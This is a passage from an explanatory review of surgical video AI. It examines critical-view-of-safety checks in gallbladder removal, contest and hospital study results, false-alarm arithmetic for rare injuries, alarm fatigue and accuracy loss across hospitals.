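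The video does not always show an injury, or the cause of an error, when it happens. In the rectal operations, raters attributed 72 of 545 coded errors to an instrument that was out of view or whose tip was not properly visible. Keyhole surgeons inflate the abdomen with gas, and Magara and colleagues note that the pressure can hold back a small bleed until the team releases the gas. In cataract surgery, the capsule often tears while the surgeon is removing the lens, but the lens blocks the view. CataractCompDetect therefore looks for the tear in a later stage, when the surgeon washes out the remaining lens material.

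Harm may also appear only after the patient has left the operating room. Three of the 30 rectal cancer patients had a leak where the surgeon had joined the bowel. Tang and Cuschieri describe a 2012 study of 46 gastric bypasses in which some patients later developed a hernia inside the abdomen or a compressed bowel. The researchers reviewed the videos and traced these problems to stitches the surgeons had left out. Operations that led to a hernia averaged 5.9 errors, compared with 0.9 in operations that led to neither problem.

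A missing stitch causes no bleeding or sudden movement, so to detect it, software has to identify which step was due and that the surgeon has moved on without it. Patient records can't easily solve this problem, because they show that a patient was harmed but not when in a four-hour video the harm was caused.

### Systems that mark anatomy

Many developers avoid these difficulties by marking anatomy, which is visible in every operation and much easier to label. GoNoGoNet, which Mascagni and colleagues describe, colours the areas where it is safe or dangerous to cut during gallbladder removal. *Latest Advancements and Future Directions in Prostate Cancer Surgery* covers a prostate system trained on 2,400 images to outline organs and instruments. Its Dice coefficient was 0.85 for the prostate and 0.74 for the bladder. The review of bleeding detectors also includes a system that colours blood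 vessels during liver surgery.

None of these three systems signals that something has gone wrong. They may help a surgeon avoid an injury, for example to a ureter, but only a trial with surgeons can show whether they do. If the surgeon cuts a marked structure, the software keeps outlining it and does not record the cut. DBT-Bleed, BLAIR, CataractCompDetect and the suturing detectors try to recognise the event itself, but each covers only one type of error or a few complications.

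## How reliable is the automated safety check in gallbladder removal?

Surgeons have an agreed standard for when enough anatomy is exposed to cut safely during gallbladder removal, called the critical view of safety. Checking it takes more than outlining the anatomy. Researchers have tested automated checks of this standard more closely than most other outputs of surgical video analysis, with mixed results. A commercial system agreed with an expert panel in 74% of 279 routine operations. The panel nearly always agreed when the system reported that the surgeon had obtained the view, but disagreed half the time when it reported that the view was missing.

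### What the surgeon has to see

The gallbladder empties through the cystic duct into the common bile duct, which carries bile from the liver to the bowel. To remove the gallbladder, the surgeon clips and cuts the cystic duct and the cystic artery. The two ducts can look alike, especially when inflammation has stuck the tissues together, and a surgeon who confuses them may cut the bile duct. Corallino, Balla and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review on the use of artificial intelligence to identify anatomical structures*, name misread anatomy as a primary cause of bile duct injuries, which often require further procedures. They put the injury rate in keyhole surgery at 0.4% to 1.5%, far above the one in 1,600 (about 0.06%) in the Texas data, so estimates depend on which patients and injuries researchers count.

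Before cutting, the surgeon should meet all three criteria of the critical view: only two structures run into the gallbladder, the hepatocystic triangle (the area beside it where the cystic duct and artery lie) is clear of fat and fibrous tissue, and the lower third of the gallbladder is separated from the liver.

The criteria work together. If a bile duct only seems to end at the gallbladder, the surgeon can usually see it continue towards the liver after clearing the tissue around it.

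Surgeons obtain the critical view of safety much less often than they could. Alapatt, Eckhoff and colleagues (2025), in *The SAGES Critical View of Safety Challenge*, cite studies in which surgeons achieved it in 90% to 95% of operations, but put the usual rate in practice at 10% to 15%. Possible reasons include overconfidence and the subjectivity of the judgement. The figures were better in their own collection of 1,000 operations, where experts found the triangle clear in 60%, two structures visible in 41% and the lower gallbladder free in 40%, so at most 40% can have met all three criteria.

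### The SAGES contest

Those 1,000 operations come from a public contest the Society of American Gastrointestinal and Endoscopic Surgeons (SAGES) held in 2024. Contributors from 54 institutions in 24 countries supplied the videos. The organisers trimmed each video to the 90 seconds before the surgeon first clips the duct or the artery, a moment SAGES calls the "point of no return".

Twenty surgeons labelled the clips after passing an exam that required them to match expert ratings at least 75% of the time. For each clip, three of them independently marked every criterion as met or not met in one frame every five seconds, and the majority opinion became the reference standard. Thirteen teams then trained software on 700 clips, and the organisers tested it on the other 300. As in live use, the software could not use later frames to judge the current one.

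Alapatt works for Scialytics, a surgical software firm. The organisers barred their own research groups from competing, but members of the competing teams, including two Theator employees, co-authored the paper.

#### Finding the frames that meet a criterion

The main measure was average precision. For each criterion, the software gives every frame a probability of meeting it, and the organisers rank the frames from highest to lowest. At each frame that does meet the criterion, they calculate the share of frames up to and including that one that meet it, and then they average these shares. For example, if two frames out of five meet the criterion and are ranked first and fourth, the shares are 1/1 and 2/4, and the average precision is 75%. A random order scores roughly the percentage of frames that meet the criterion.

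| Average precision | Two structures | Triangle clear | Lower gallbladder free | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order (approximate) | 12% | 24% | 14% | 17% |
| Organisers' baseline, an existing model | 48.9% | 73.4% | 54.9% | 59.1% |
| Farm (Stanford University) | 56.7% | 85.3% | 65.3% | 69.1% |
| Theator | 59.1% | 83.6% | 63.9% | 68.9% |
| SDS-HD (German Cancer Research Center) | 56.5% | 83.9% | 66.0% | 68.8% |

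The top three teams scored too closely to rank. Seven of the 13 teams did worse than the baseline, and three of those performed close to random ordering. The software was worst at recognising the two structures, the duct and the artery. This is probably the hardest criterion to check, because it requires finding both and ruling out a third structure that fat or an instrument may be hiding.

Alapatt and colleagues write that the leading systems are approaching expert level, but they compare the systems with a hypothetical expert who takes the minority side in every disagreement, which is the worst a panel member could do. The comparison is still useful, because such an expert is right only when the panel is unanimous. The expert's accuracy therefore equals the share of unanimous frames, which was 77.3% for two structures.

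All three experts agreed 77.3% of the time, and when they split, two of the three were in the majority. An average panel member therefore sided with the majority 77.3% + 2/3 × 22.7% = 92.4% of the time. The next table gives the same calculation for the other criteria.

| Accuracy | Two structures | Triangle clear | Lower gallbladder free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "not met" (approximate) | 88% | 76% | 86% |
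| Theator's software | 89.9% | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Average member of the panel | 92.4% | 90.9% | 94.1% |

The software scores slightly lower than a single expert, but the comparison favours the experts because their votes count towards the majority they are compared with. On the two-structures criterion, the software is also only about two points better than a program that never marks it as met.

In the paper, Theator's software was right on all three criteria at once in 75.6% of frames, and none of the five most accurate teams exceeded 92.4% on any single criterion. SAGES's own *Critical View of Safety (CVS) Challenge Summary Report* (2025) names Theator as the top team and puts the winning team's agreement with the experts at about 96%, a figure the paper's scores don't support. Intuitive, Medtronic and Olympus, which make surgical equipment, each gave the contest $35,000.

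#### Matching the experts' doubts

The contest also tested calibration. Each expert had rated their confidence in labelling the clip from 0 to 1, and the organisers combined labels and confidence into a target probability:

y = 1/3 × Σ [0.5 + (l − 0.5) × c]

Here l is 1 if the expert considered the criterion met and 0 if not, and c is the expert's confidence. Suppose two experts answer "met" with confidence 0.8 and 0.6, and a third answers "not met" with confidence 0.5. Their terms are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.25, so the target is 0.65. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the software's probability and this target, so lower is better.

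Theator won with a score of 0.022, which corresponds to a typical error of about 15 percentage points. The baseline scored 0.124, or about 35 points. This improvement of more than 80% is less impressive than it looks, because the team CVS HUST, whose ranking of frames was no better than random, scored 0.043, ahead of Farm's 0.058.

This is possible because most targets are similar. In most frames the experts agree that a criterion is not met. Their average confidence in the test clips was 0.58, which gives these frames a target of about 0.2. Software can get close to this target by giving nearly every frame a low but not extreme probability. A good Brier score in this contest therefore doesn't show that the software can tell a safe view from an unsafe one.

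#### Less familiar conditions

To measure robustness, the organisers regrouped the test clips by features such as camera make, country and the use of a surgical robot. They calculated average precision for ten such groups and used the second-lowest score. SDS-HD won with 59.1%, almost ten points below its score on the full test. The baseline scored 50.6%. When scored on only two structures, the leading three teams fell to between 37% and 42%.

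Even these conditions were easier than those in an operating room. The organisers left out operations in which the surgeon changed plan because it was unsafe to continue, for example by removing only part of the gallbladder or switching to open surgery. They also used people to find the moment of clipping, whereas live software would have to detect that the surgeon was about to clip.

### A commercial system in 279 routine operations

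Theator's entry came first overall in the contest. The best evidence on everyday surgery is about the company's commercial platform, which may have used a different version from the contest entry. In *AI-based computer vision as an adjunct tool for CVS documentation*, Dayan, Ortenzi and Nizri (2026) studied 279 consecutive operations from 2022 and 2023 at the Tel Aviv hospital where two of them also measured idle camera time. All three had previously published with Theator's co-founder, Tamir Wolf.

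The platform analysed each video automatically, gave a yes or no for each criterion, and counted the view as achieved only if all three answers were yes. Three expert surgeons watched every video twice, and the reference standard was the answer that at least two of them agreed on.

| | Platform: achieved | Platform: not achieved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts: achieved | 144 | 63 | 207 |
| Experts: not achieved | 10 | 62 | 72 |
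| Total | 154 | 125 | 279 |

A "positive" here is a view that the surgeon achieved, so specificity is the measure of how well the platform catches missing views.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 144/207 | 69.6% |
| Specificity | 62/72 | 86.1% |
| "Achieved" verdicts that were right | 144/154 | 93.5% |
| "Not achieved" verdicts that were right | 62/125 | 49.6% |
| Overall agreement | (144 + 62)/279 | 73.8% |

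The overall agreement is a poor measure of reliability, because a program that always answered "achieved" would have matched the experts in 74.2% of operations. The platform's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was 0.45.

Experts disagreed with half of the "not achieved" verdicts (63 of 125). A hospital quality team could still watch only the 125 flagged videos, skip the other 154 and find 62 of the 72 in which the view was missing. A flag is much less useful for judging one surgeon's operation, because the probability that the view was missing rises only from 26% to 50%.

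Even a correct flag doesn't prove that the surgeon did anything wrong. When inflammation makes the view unsafe to pursue, the surgeon is right to stop, and Dayan and colleagues argue that surgeons should record the reason rather than have the decision count against them.

#### The surgeon's own report

Hospitals currently rely on the surgeon's written report, which did far worse at recording missing views. Reports recorded the view as achieved in 258 of the 279 operations and not achieved in nine, and did not mention it in 12. The experts found the view missing in 72 operations, but the reports recorded this in only seven of them.

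Dayan and colleagues put the reports' sensitivity at 99.0% (199/201) and their specificity at 10.6% (7/66), excluding the 12 reports that did not mention the view. Counting those 12 as "not achieved" would lower sensitivity to 96.1% and raise specificity to 18.1%, which is still very low.

The reports and the platform each agreed with the experts 73.8% of the time. But the reports recorded the view as achieved in nearly all the operations where it was absent, while the platform missed nearly a third of the views that surgeons had achieved. Dayan and colleagues suggest that the reports overstated success because surgeons write them afterwards from memory, often using templates that assume a full view, and may worry about legal consequences.

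#### How far three experts agreed

The experts all agreed in 75% of operations. Their Fleiss' kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to three or more raters, was 0.58. Each expert was much more consistent when rating the same operation again, with a kappa between 0.83 and 0.92. Most of the disagreement therefore seems to come from different standards for an adequate view rather than from carelessness.

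Dayan and colleagues attribute part of the platform's modest kappa to disagreement among the experts, but this cannot explain most of the errors. The experts split in 70 operations, with one dissenter each time, so on average each expert contradicted the majority in about 23 operations, compared with 73 for the platform. The experts have an advantage because their own votes count towards the majority, but that is unlikely to account for a threefold difference.

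#### Inflamed gallbladders and a strict rule

The platform also graded each gallbladder on the Parkland scale, from 1 (normal) to 5 (most severe disease). It put 233 of the 279 operations in grades 3 to 5. The area under the ROC curve was 0.76 for these operations and 0.87 for the 46 milder ones. For a system that answers only yes or no, this area is the average of sensitivity and specificity.

The drop was larger for some individual criteria:

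| Area under the curve | Grades 1–2 | Grades 3–5 |
|---|---|---|
| Triangle clear | 0.96 | 0.66 |
| Lower gallbladder free | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| Two structures | 0.86 | 0.77 |

The platform scored 0.66 when judging the triangle in diseased gallbladders, which is closer to chance than to a perfect result. Surgeons are also most likely to misread the anatomy in these operations. The exact size of the drop is uncertain because there were only 46 milder cases.

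Overall, the platform matched the experts least often on the two-structures criterion, in 71% of operations compared with about 90% for each of the other criteria. Dayan and colleagues suspect this is because the software requires the view to be complete before the surgeon cuts anything. If the surgeon divides the duct or artery and then dissects even slightly more, the platform tends to record the view as not achieved. Some of the 63 contradicted verdicts may therefore reflect a stricter definition rather than a failure to recognise anatomy. Relaxing the rule would remove some of them, but the platform might then also pass operations in which the surgeon cut too early.

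The hospital was already using the platform in a programme to get surgeons to obtain the view more often, which probably explains the high rate of 74%. Where surgeons obtain it less often, a larger share of "not achieved" results would be correct, even if the software performed the same.

### Perfect agreement in 40 elective operations

Other studies report much better results. In 2024, Petracchi and colleagues tested a system live in 40 operations, and it agreed with three blinded surgeons on the view every time. According to Corallino and colleagues, the study included only planned operations for gallstones with symptoms or mild inflammation. Even with no errors in 40 operations, the true error rate could be as high as about 9%.

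The choice of patients probably explains much of the contrast with Tel Aviv. Corallino and colleagues reviewed 25 studies of anatomy recognition and safety checks, seven of which excluded badly inflamed gallbladders in some way. One excluded every patient with a Parkland grade of 3 or more, a rule that would have removed 233 of the 279 operations in Tel Aviv.

*The digital scalpel*, a 2026 review, makes the same objection to the evidence as a whole, because nearly all of it comes from planned operations at single hospitals, mostly on gallbladders with little inflammation, where a good surgeon least needs help. The review also describes a second live study, in which the software confirmed the view whenever the operating surgeons had achieved it and never when inflammation or distorted anatomy had prevented it. That is encouraging, but the reference standard was those surgeons' own judgement,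 and the written reports in Tel Aviv suggest that surgeons can be generous when judging whether they achieved the view.

Patient selection can't explain every difference. Corallino and colleagues also list a 2024 study of Theator's platform by Fried and colleagues, with an accuracy of 95%. It too covered 279 operations and excluded none for difficulty. Dayan, Ortenzi, Nizri and Wolf were among its authors, and their 2026 study drew on the same improvement programme. The two studies may therefore cover largely the same operations, yet the later accuracy is 21 percentage points lower. The earlier study used two experts and the later one used three. If the operations are the same, much of the gap must come from how the researchers checked the answers or defined accuracy.

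### Language models that give reasons

Most of these systems output a verdict or a probability without an explanation. Vision-language models, the kind that Zhang and colleagues tested, could also explain their output, so a surgeon could see where a judgement went wrong. But models of this kind do the safety check poorly if they haven't had surgical training.

You, Goldberg and colleagues (2026), in *Sum-of-Checks*, tried to improve such models by breaking the question into smaller ones. Surgeons wrote a list of checks for each criterion, such as whether the liver surface is visible or an instrument blocks the view, and gave each check a weight. The model answers every check separately, and an "uncertain" counts as a no. A fixed formula then combines the answers:

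score = Σ w × r

In this formula, r is 1 for a yes and 0 otherwise, and the weights w add up to 1. If the checks answered yes have a combined weight of 0.6, the score is 0.6. This is above the threshold of 0.5, so the criterion counts as met. Because the formula is fixed, a surgeon can trace a wrong result to the check that caused it.

The researchers tested three general-purpose models from 2025 on 791 frames from Endoscapes, a public set of gallbladder videos. The checks raised average precision for all three, but only to 34–37%. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 37.0% and the much smaller GPT-4.1 mini 36.9%, so using a larger model did not clearly help. The gain depended on showing the model four carefully chosen example frames. Without them, GPT-4.1 mini fell to 30.5%, little better than the 29.7% it scored when asked the question directly.

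The models were consistent on checks of picture quality, such as whether an instrument blocked the view, but much less reliable on checks of the anatomy, which determines whether it is safe to cut.

Xu, Luo and Chen (2026), in *Structured Reasoning Agentic Framework for Interpretable Critical View of Safety Assessment*, got much further by adding surgical training. Their system, ReasonCVS, works in three stages:

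1. An image model trained on labelled surgical frames outlines the organs, ducts and instruments. The software turns the outlines into a map of which structures are present and how they lie relative to one another.
2. A vision-language model uses the map and close-up pictures to answer detailed questions about each criterion, and gives a confidence for each answer.
3. A language model trained for this task weighs the answers, decides whether each criterion is met and writes an explanation.

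The table compares the two approaches with earlier systems on Endoscapes. You et al. used half the official test frames, so small differences between the two papers' results mean little.

| System | Surgical training | Average precision | Reported in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, asked directly | None | 30.9% | You and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with surgeons' checks | Four example frames | 37.0% | You and colleagues |
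| ResNet50, a standard image network | Labelled frames | 51.5% | Xu and colleagues |
| SV2LSTG, the best earlier system | Labelled frames and outlined anatomy | 64.3% | Xu and colleagues |
| ReasonCVS | Labelled frames and outlined anatomy | 68.1% | Xu and colleagues |

Even an ordinary image network trained on labelled frames performs much better than a general-purpose model with expert-written checks. The stronger general-purpose models released in 2026 might narrow the gap, but neither paper tested unmodified versions of them on this task.

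ReasonCVS improved most on the cleared-triangle criterion, scoring 62.9% compared with 56.4% for SV2LSTG. On the two-structures criterion it scored 67.5%, slightly below an older system's 67.9%, so its reasoning stages brought no improvement there. That criterion was also difficult for the contest teams and Theator's platform.

A certified surgeon rated 30 of ReasonCVS's explanations, and most scored 4 or 5 out of 5 for clinical sense. An untrained version of the same language model mostly scored 1 or 2. However, ReasonCVS was trained to imitate arguments written by another model, Gemini 3 Pro, which had been given the correct verdict along with the evidence. ReasonCVS may therefore have learned to write a persuasive case for whichever verdict it reaches. The surgeon's ratings are not separated by whether the verdict was correct, so they can't show whether a surgeon would notice a wrong one.

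## How many alarms would be false?

Most alarms for a rare injury would be false, even from a detector with good test scores. But how often a surgeon gets a false alarm depends largely on how many judgements the software makes during an operation.

### A good detector and a rare injury

Suppose an injury occurs in 0.5% of operations, and a detector that gives one result per operation has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. This table uses these invented figures to show the detector's results for 10,000 operations.

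| | Injury | No injury | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 45 | 498 | 543 |
| No alarm | 5 | 9,452 | 9,457 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

The detector catches 45 of the 50 injuries, yet only about 8% of its alarms are right (45 of 543). Its 5% error rate applies to 9,950 operations, while its 90% success rate applies to just 50. If p is the proportion of operations with the injury, the share of alarms that are right is

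p × sensitivity / [p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)]

A test can easily hide this problem. If developers try the same detector on 100 videos with an injury and 100 without, it gives 90 correct alarms and 5 false ones, so about 95% of its alarms are right.

Cosma, Molnar and colleagues (2026) describe a real test with this weakness in *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*. The test used 499 short clips, 468 of which showed the common bile duct. The program detected the duct in 465 of those and had an accuracy of 94%, but it also reported a duct in 25 of the 31 clips without one. If only 31 clips had shown the duct and 468 had not, fewer than 8% of its detections would have been correct at the same error rates.

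Real injury rates vary with the operation and the definition. Ryu, Kamada and colleagues (2026), in *AI‐Assisted Recognition of Actual Ureteral and Pancreatic Injuries in Laparoscopic Colorectal Surgery*, cite rates of 0.28% to 1.5% for ureteral injury in bowel surgery. Cosma and colleagues put major bile duct injury at about 0.15% to 0.36% of keyhole gallbladder removals. Higher estimates also count lesser injuries and bile leaks. The next table applies the invented detector to these rates.

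| Injury | Rate | False alarms per injury caught | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ureter, highest estimate | 1.5% | 4 | 22% |
| Invented example | 0.5% | 11 | 8% |
| Major bile duct, highest estimate | 0.36% | 15 | 6% |
| Ureter, lowest estimate | 0.28% | 20 | 5% |
| Major bile duct, lowest estimate | 0.15% | 37 | 3% |

At a rate of 0.5%, the detector would need a specificity of about 99.5% for half of its alarms to be right. That is hard to achieve and hard to prove. Even if the detector gave no false alarms in testing, developers would need about 660 injury-free operations to be reasonably sure of that specificity. The median test set in the 2023 papers that Reinke and colleagues examined had 22 videos.

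A detector can be useful even when most of its alarms are false. A surgeon who did 200 of these operations a year would get about 11 alarms, less than one a month, and ten of them would be false. After an alarm, the probability of an injury would be 8% rather than 0.5%, which may well justify another look before closing. Ryu and colleagues, one of whom works for the surgical software company Anaut, point out that suspecting an injury and then checking can be proper safety behaviour in real surgery.

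### From operations to seconds

Live software makes a new judgement at least once a second, rather than once per operation, so small error rates add up quickly. Suppose it wrongly reports an injury in 0.1% of seconds. Its specificity per second is 99.9%, but an hour has 3,600 seconds, so the team gets an average of 3.6 false alerts an hour. If the errors are independent, 97% of one-hour operations will have at least one. To limit false alarms to 5% of one-hour operations, as in the first example, the software could give only one false alert in about 20 hours of video.

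In practice the errors are not independent, because a reflection or a smear of blood can cause errors for several seconds and produce one long alert instead of several short ones. An error rate per frame therefore doesn't convert directly into alerts per hour. Colonoscopy software, which marks possible growths called polyps on live video of the bowel, is an example. *A prospective comparison of two computer aided detection systems* reports false positives in 3.2% of frames for one product and 0.6% for the other, about a fivefold difference. The products produced 3.28 and 1.24 false alarms per minute, less than a threefold difference.

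The count also depends on which alerts researchers include. *Computer-Aided Detection False Positives in Colonoscopy* (2021) lists studies that found far fewer than one false positive per procedure and others that found about 27, even though some of the videos came from the same trial. Some researchers ignored brief alerts, and more than 90% of false positives lasted less than half a second.

### Fewer false alarms, later warnings

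Developers can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold. Suppose a higher threshold in the first example lowers sensitivity to 70% and raises specificity to 99%. False alarms fall from 498 to about 100, and 26% of alarms are correct. But the detector misses 15 injuries instead of 5. Surgeons get about 40 fewer false alarms for each additional missed injury, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how much trouble a false alarm causes.

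Another method is to alert only after several positive seconds in a row. If false positives occurred independently in 0.1% of seconds, two in a row would happen only about once in 280 hours. But in practice false positives tend to last. If half of them continue into the next second, a two-second rule only halves the number of false alerts.

The rule also makes the software miss more short events. Suppose the software recognises an event in 80% of the seconds it is visible, and each second is again independent of the others. It then catches 96% of two-second events if one positive second is enough for an alert, but only 64% if both seconds must be positive.

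*SurgStreamer* (Xiang and Heiselman, 2026) used a two-second rule in software that monitors gallbladder operations for events a surgical team has asked about, such as an instrument coming into view. The software also treats an instrument as present once its probability has stayed above one threshold for a set time, and as gone once it has stayed below another. With a single threshold, a probability fluctuating around it could trigger repeated alerts.

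In 12 test operations, SurgStreamer gave 0.67 false alerts an hour for each active request. At that rate, a team with ten active requests would get almost seven false alerts an hour. Correct alerts typically came one second after the event. The requests were for ordinary events in the operation, not errors or injuries, and the average F1 score was still only 0.60.

Using a longer stretch of video can remove more false alarms, but it has greater drawbacks. Abdi, Valiuddin and colleagues (2026) measured this in *A Closed-Form Temporal Readout for Surgical Triplet Recognition*, using software that names the instrument, action and tissue in videos of gallbladder surgery. They added STRIDE, which combines the current frame with averages over roughly the last 2, 8 and 32 seconds. They ran seven recognition systems with and without it, and set the thresholds so that recall was always 50%.

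| Average of seven systems | Without STRIDE | With STRIDE |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms per second, all actions together | 0.98 | 0.58 |
| Delay in recognising the start of an action | 6.4 s | 9.3 s |
| Actions of 10 seconds or more with no detection in the first 30 seconds | 12.2% | 19.6% |

False alarms fell by 41% to 0.58 a second, which is still about 2,000 an hour across the 100 combinations the software looks for. No surgeon could work with that many live alerts. The delay is also a problem because clipping can be over in seconds. Abdi and colleagues add that STRIDE can't distinguish an action that has ended from one that is briefly hidden.

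Software that waits longer before raising an alarm doesn't always miss more. In the colonoscopy comparison, the product with fewer false alarms took 1.0 seconds to react to a polyp and the other took 0.5, but both found all 80 polyps. A polyp stays in place while the doctor looks around, but the software may have much less time to warn a surgeon who is about to cut a duct.

### What surgical studies count

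Few surgical studies report how many alerts a team would get in an hour or an operation. Buchanan and colleagues found 41 different performance measures in their review, *Surgical computer vision for intraoperative decision-support*, and the most common were summary scores such as accuracy, recall and F1. Magara and colleagues' table of results for 21 AI systems for bleeding has no alert rate per hour or operation. Cosma and colleagues say that even studies that ran software during live gallbladder surgery reported alert frequency inconsistently, and they want researchers to report false detections per unit of time and how long each one lasts.

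Some studies count false positives per image. *AI-based visualization of loose connective tissue as a dissectable layer* (Kumazu, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested software that colours loose connective tissue, the layer in which surgeons can separate organs safely. Some of the researchers work for Anaut, which makes the software. Ten outside surgeons each compared 50 still images with the software's coloured versions and assessed any areas it had coloured wrongly.

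| Surgeons' judgement | Ratings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No false positives | 237 | 47.4% |
| False positives with negligible impact | 155 | 31.0% |
| False positives with no impact on judgement or technique | 90 | 18.0% |
| False positives with minor impact | 14 | 2.8% |
| False positives with an unacceptable effect on surgery | 4 | 0.8% |

Surgeons reported false positives in 52.6% of the 500 ratings but considered most of them harmless. These coloured patches were mainly on instruments or in places that obviously contained no connective tissue, so they were easy to dismiss. Such patches are also less disruptive than an alarm, because nobody has to respond to them.

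However, the images were unusually favourable. An outside committee chose frames that clearly showed the tissue in the centre, and left out those where bleeding, smoke or inflammation obscured or altered it, as well as scenes in which the operation was not going smoothly. The results are therefore a poor guide to false positives in difficult surgery, and a count from still images can't show how often the colouring would flicker or mislead during an hour of video.

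The surgeons also watched ten 30-second clips with the software's output on a second screen. They reported no stress in 57 of 100 ratings and high stress in one. They were in a laboratory with no patient to look after, so this is weak evidence about how they would react while operating.

### Alarm fatigue in other parts of the hospital

People who hear too many alarms for too long pay less attention to them and respond late or not at all. *Evidence-based practices for prevention and management of medical device alarm fatigue*, which concerns anaesthesia staff, calls this alarm fatigue. It can offset the benefit of a detector's high sensitivity. If a detector caught 90% of injuries but the team acted on only half of its alarms, regardless of which were right, the team would respond to only 45% of injuries.

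The evidence for alarm fatigue is indirect because it comes from other devices and mostly from other staff. *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses* cites studies in which 74% to 99% of alarms needed no attention or treatment. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* includes a survey in which 93% of nurses said that alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms, though their answers may differ from what they do.

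Measured response times suggest a more limited effect. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, recorded 396,011 monitor alarms at three Swedish hospitals, about one every 30 seconds at the two busier sites. Staff typically took 11 seconds to confirm a high-severity alarm and 132 seconds to confirm a low-severity one. An extra 128 alarms an hour slowed their response to high-severity alarms by one second, while only about five extra slowed their response to low-severity alarms by the same amount. Staff apparently let the less important alarms wait. If surgeons do the same, how quickly they respond to the software's alerts will depend largely on whether they still take them seriously after a run of false ones.

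A closer comparison is software that warns of low blood pressure before it happens. In *Evaluation of hypotension prediction index software in patients undergoing orthotopic liver transplantation*, Cywinski, Li and colleagues found that the software had high sensitivity but poor specificity in the operating room and gave many false alarms. They warn that such alarms can lead to unnecessary treatment and distract from other work.

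*Hypotension prediction index to predict hemodynamic instability related to renal replacement therapy* reports that the same index had a sensitivity of 99.7% and a specificity of 81.6% in intensive care patients while a machine filtered their blood. Only 54.7% of its alarms were right. These figures imply that the event it predicts followed about 18% of the time, so it is far more common than a cut ureter. Almost half of the gastric bypass bleeding detector's flags were also false, although nearly a quarter of its test clips contained bleeding.

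Anaesthesia researchers report such alarms in a way that would also suit surgical video. Rellum, Noteboom and colleagues (2025), in *The hypotension prediction index versus mean arterial pressure in predicting intraoperative hypotension*, measured the time from alert to event, the share of alerts that were right and the share of events missed. They also compared the index with a plain blood-pressure threshold, which shows whether the more complex alarm improves on a simple one.

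### The same errors in a later review

A false alarm during surgery interrupts someone holding instruments inside a patient. The surgeon may have to stop, clean the lens or expose more tissue to rule out an injury, and the extra dissection has its own risks. After the operation, a false alarm takes a reviewer a few minutes to check, and the reviewer can pause the video, replay it and ask a colleague.

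In the first example, the software flags 543 of 10,000 operations. If a reviewer spends five minutes on each, they will find 45 injuries in about 45 hours, or about one an hour. Watching all 10,000 operations in full would take about 10,000 hours if each lasted an hour. A hospital can decide in advance how many hours of checking it will pay for, so it could lower the threshold to find more injuries.

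Cosma and colleagues argue on similar grounds that documentation, selecting videos for review, teaching and quality checks are better early uses than guiding a surgeon's next cut. They describe a program that picks out a short clip of the critical view of safety for the hospital's records. In a study at four centres, a quarter of the program's 144 clips failed to document the view properly. When a clip is inadequate, a reviewer can open the full recording.

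These savings depend on a person checking the flags, because even the commercial safety check in Tel Aviv was wrong in half of its "not achieved" verdicts. Checking the flags also would not reveal the five injuries that the software missed.

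## Do the systems work in hospitals they were not trained on?

Accuracy usually falls in hospitals the systems were not trained on, sometimes steeply. In the clearest experiment, software named the phase of a gastric bypass correctly in 90% of frames when trained on videos from the same hospital, but in only 64% when trained on videos from a different one. Adding labelled videos from the test hospital to the training set restored the accuracy. Newer models have trained on millions of frames, but few of their tests used hospitals absent from the training data.

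### What differs between hospitals

Domain shift has several causes, and a new hospital usually brings more than one of them. The picture may differ. In *Challenges in multi-centric generalization*, Lavanchy, Ramesh and colleagues (2024) combined gastric bypass videos from Bern, recorded in a nearly square format of 720 × 576 pixels, with widescreen videos from Strasbourg. Many networks resize every frame to the same square, which distorts a widescreen picture more. Compression also blurs fine texture. Hospitals buy instruments from different makers too, so a network trained on one clip applier may not recognise another.

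Surgeons may also do the same operation in a different order. *Novel ways to explore surgical interventions in randomised controlled trials* describes two centres where every gastric bypass had the same six phases. One centre joined the loops of small bowel before making the stomach pouch, and the other made the pouch first. Software that uses the preceding minutes to work out the current phase can learn one order and misidentify phases when the order changes.

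Patients differ as well. Children have smaller organs than adults, and in some patients fat hides the landmarks. Severe disease can lower the software's accuracy even at the hospitals that supplied its training videos. *Artificial intelligence for phase recognition in complex laparoscopic cholecystectomy* tested software on 77 gallbladder operations from five such hospitals. Accuracy was 92% in the simplest operations and 81% in the most complex. A hospital that treats more emergencies than the training hospitals did should therefore expect lower accuracy, even if its cameras are identical.

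Hospitals can also label the same operation differently, which changes the standard used to score the software. If one group of surgeons marks the start of "dissection" at the first touch and another at the first cut, software trained on one convention can score lower under the other even when it has tracked the operation correctly. Labels agreed on by several experts may reduce this problem. In *Rethinking Generalization Performance of Surgical Phase Recognition with Expert-Generated Annotations* (2021), models trained on consensus labels scored highest in every comparison.

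### Training in Bern, testing in Strasbourg

Lavanchy and colleagues' collection, MultiBypass140, has 70 videos from each hospital, labelled with 12 phases and 46 finer steps. They used 40 of each hospital's videos for training, 10 for checks during development and 20 for testing. Their main system combined an image network with temporal convolutions that used only past frames. The table shows how well it recognised phases.

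| Training videos | Bern: accuracy | Bern: F1 | Strasbourg: accuracy | Strasbourg: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same hospital | 85.3% | 62.4% | 90.2% | 79.9% |
| Other hospital | 72.4% | 39.1% | 64.4% | 33.1% |
| Both hospitals | 85.6% | 60.6% | 90.2% | 81.9% |

Training only on videos from the other hospital lowered F1 by 23 points in Bern and 47 in Strasbourg. Accuracy in recognizing the finer steps also fell, from 77.8% to 44.9% in Strasbourg.

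The two hospitals did the operation differently. Strasbourg's surgeons routinely divided the omentum, a fatty apron that hangs over the bowel, and closed two gaps in the tissue that carries the bowel's blood vessels. Bern's surgeons did not routinely do either. The average operation had ten phases and lasted 111 minutes in Strasbourg, compared with eight phases and 73 minutes in Bern. A model trained on Bern's videos therefore had few examples of some phases that occur in nearly every Strasbourg operation.

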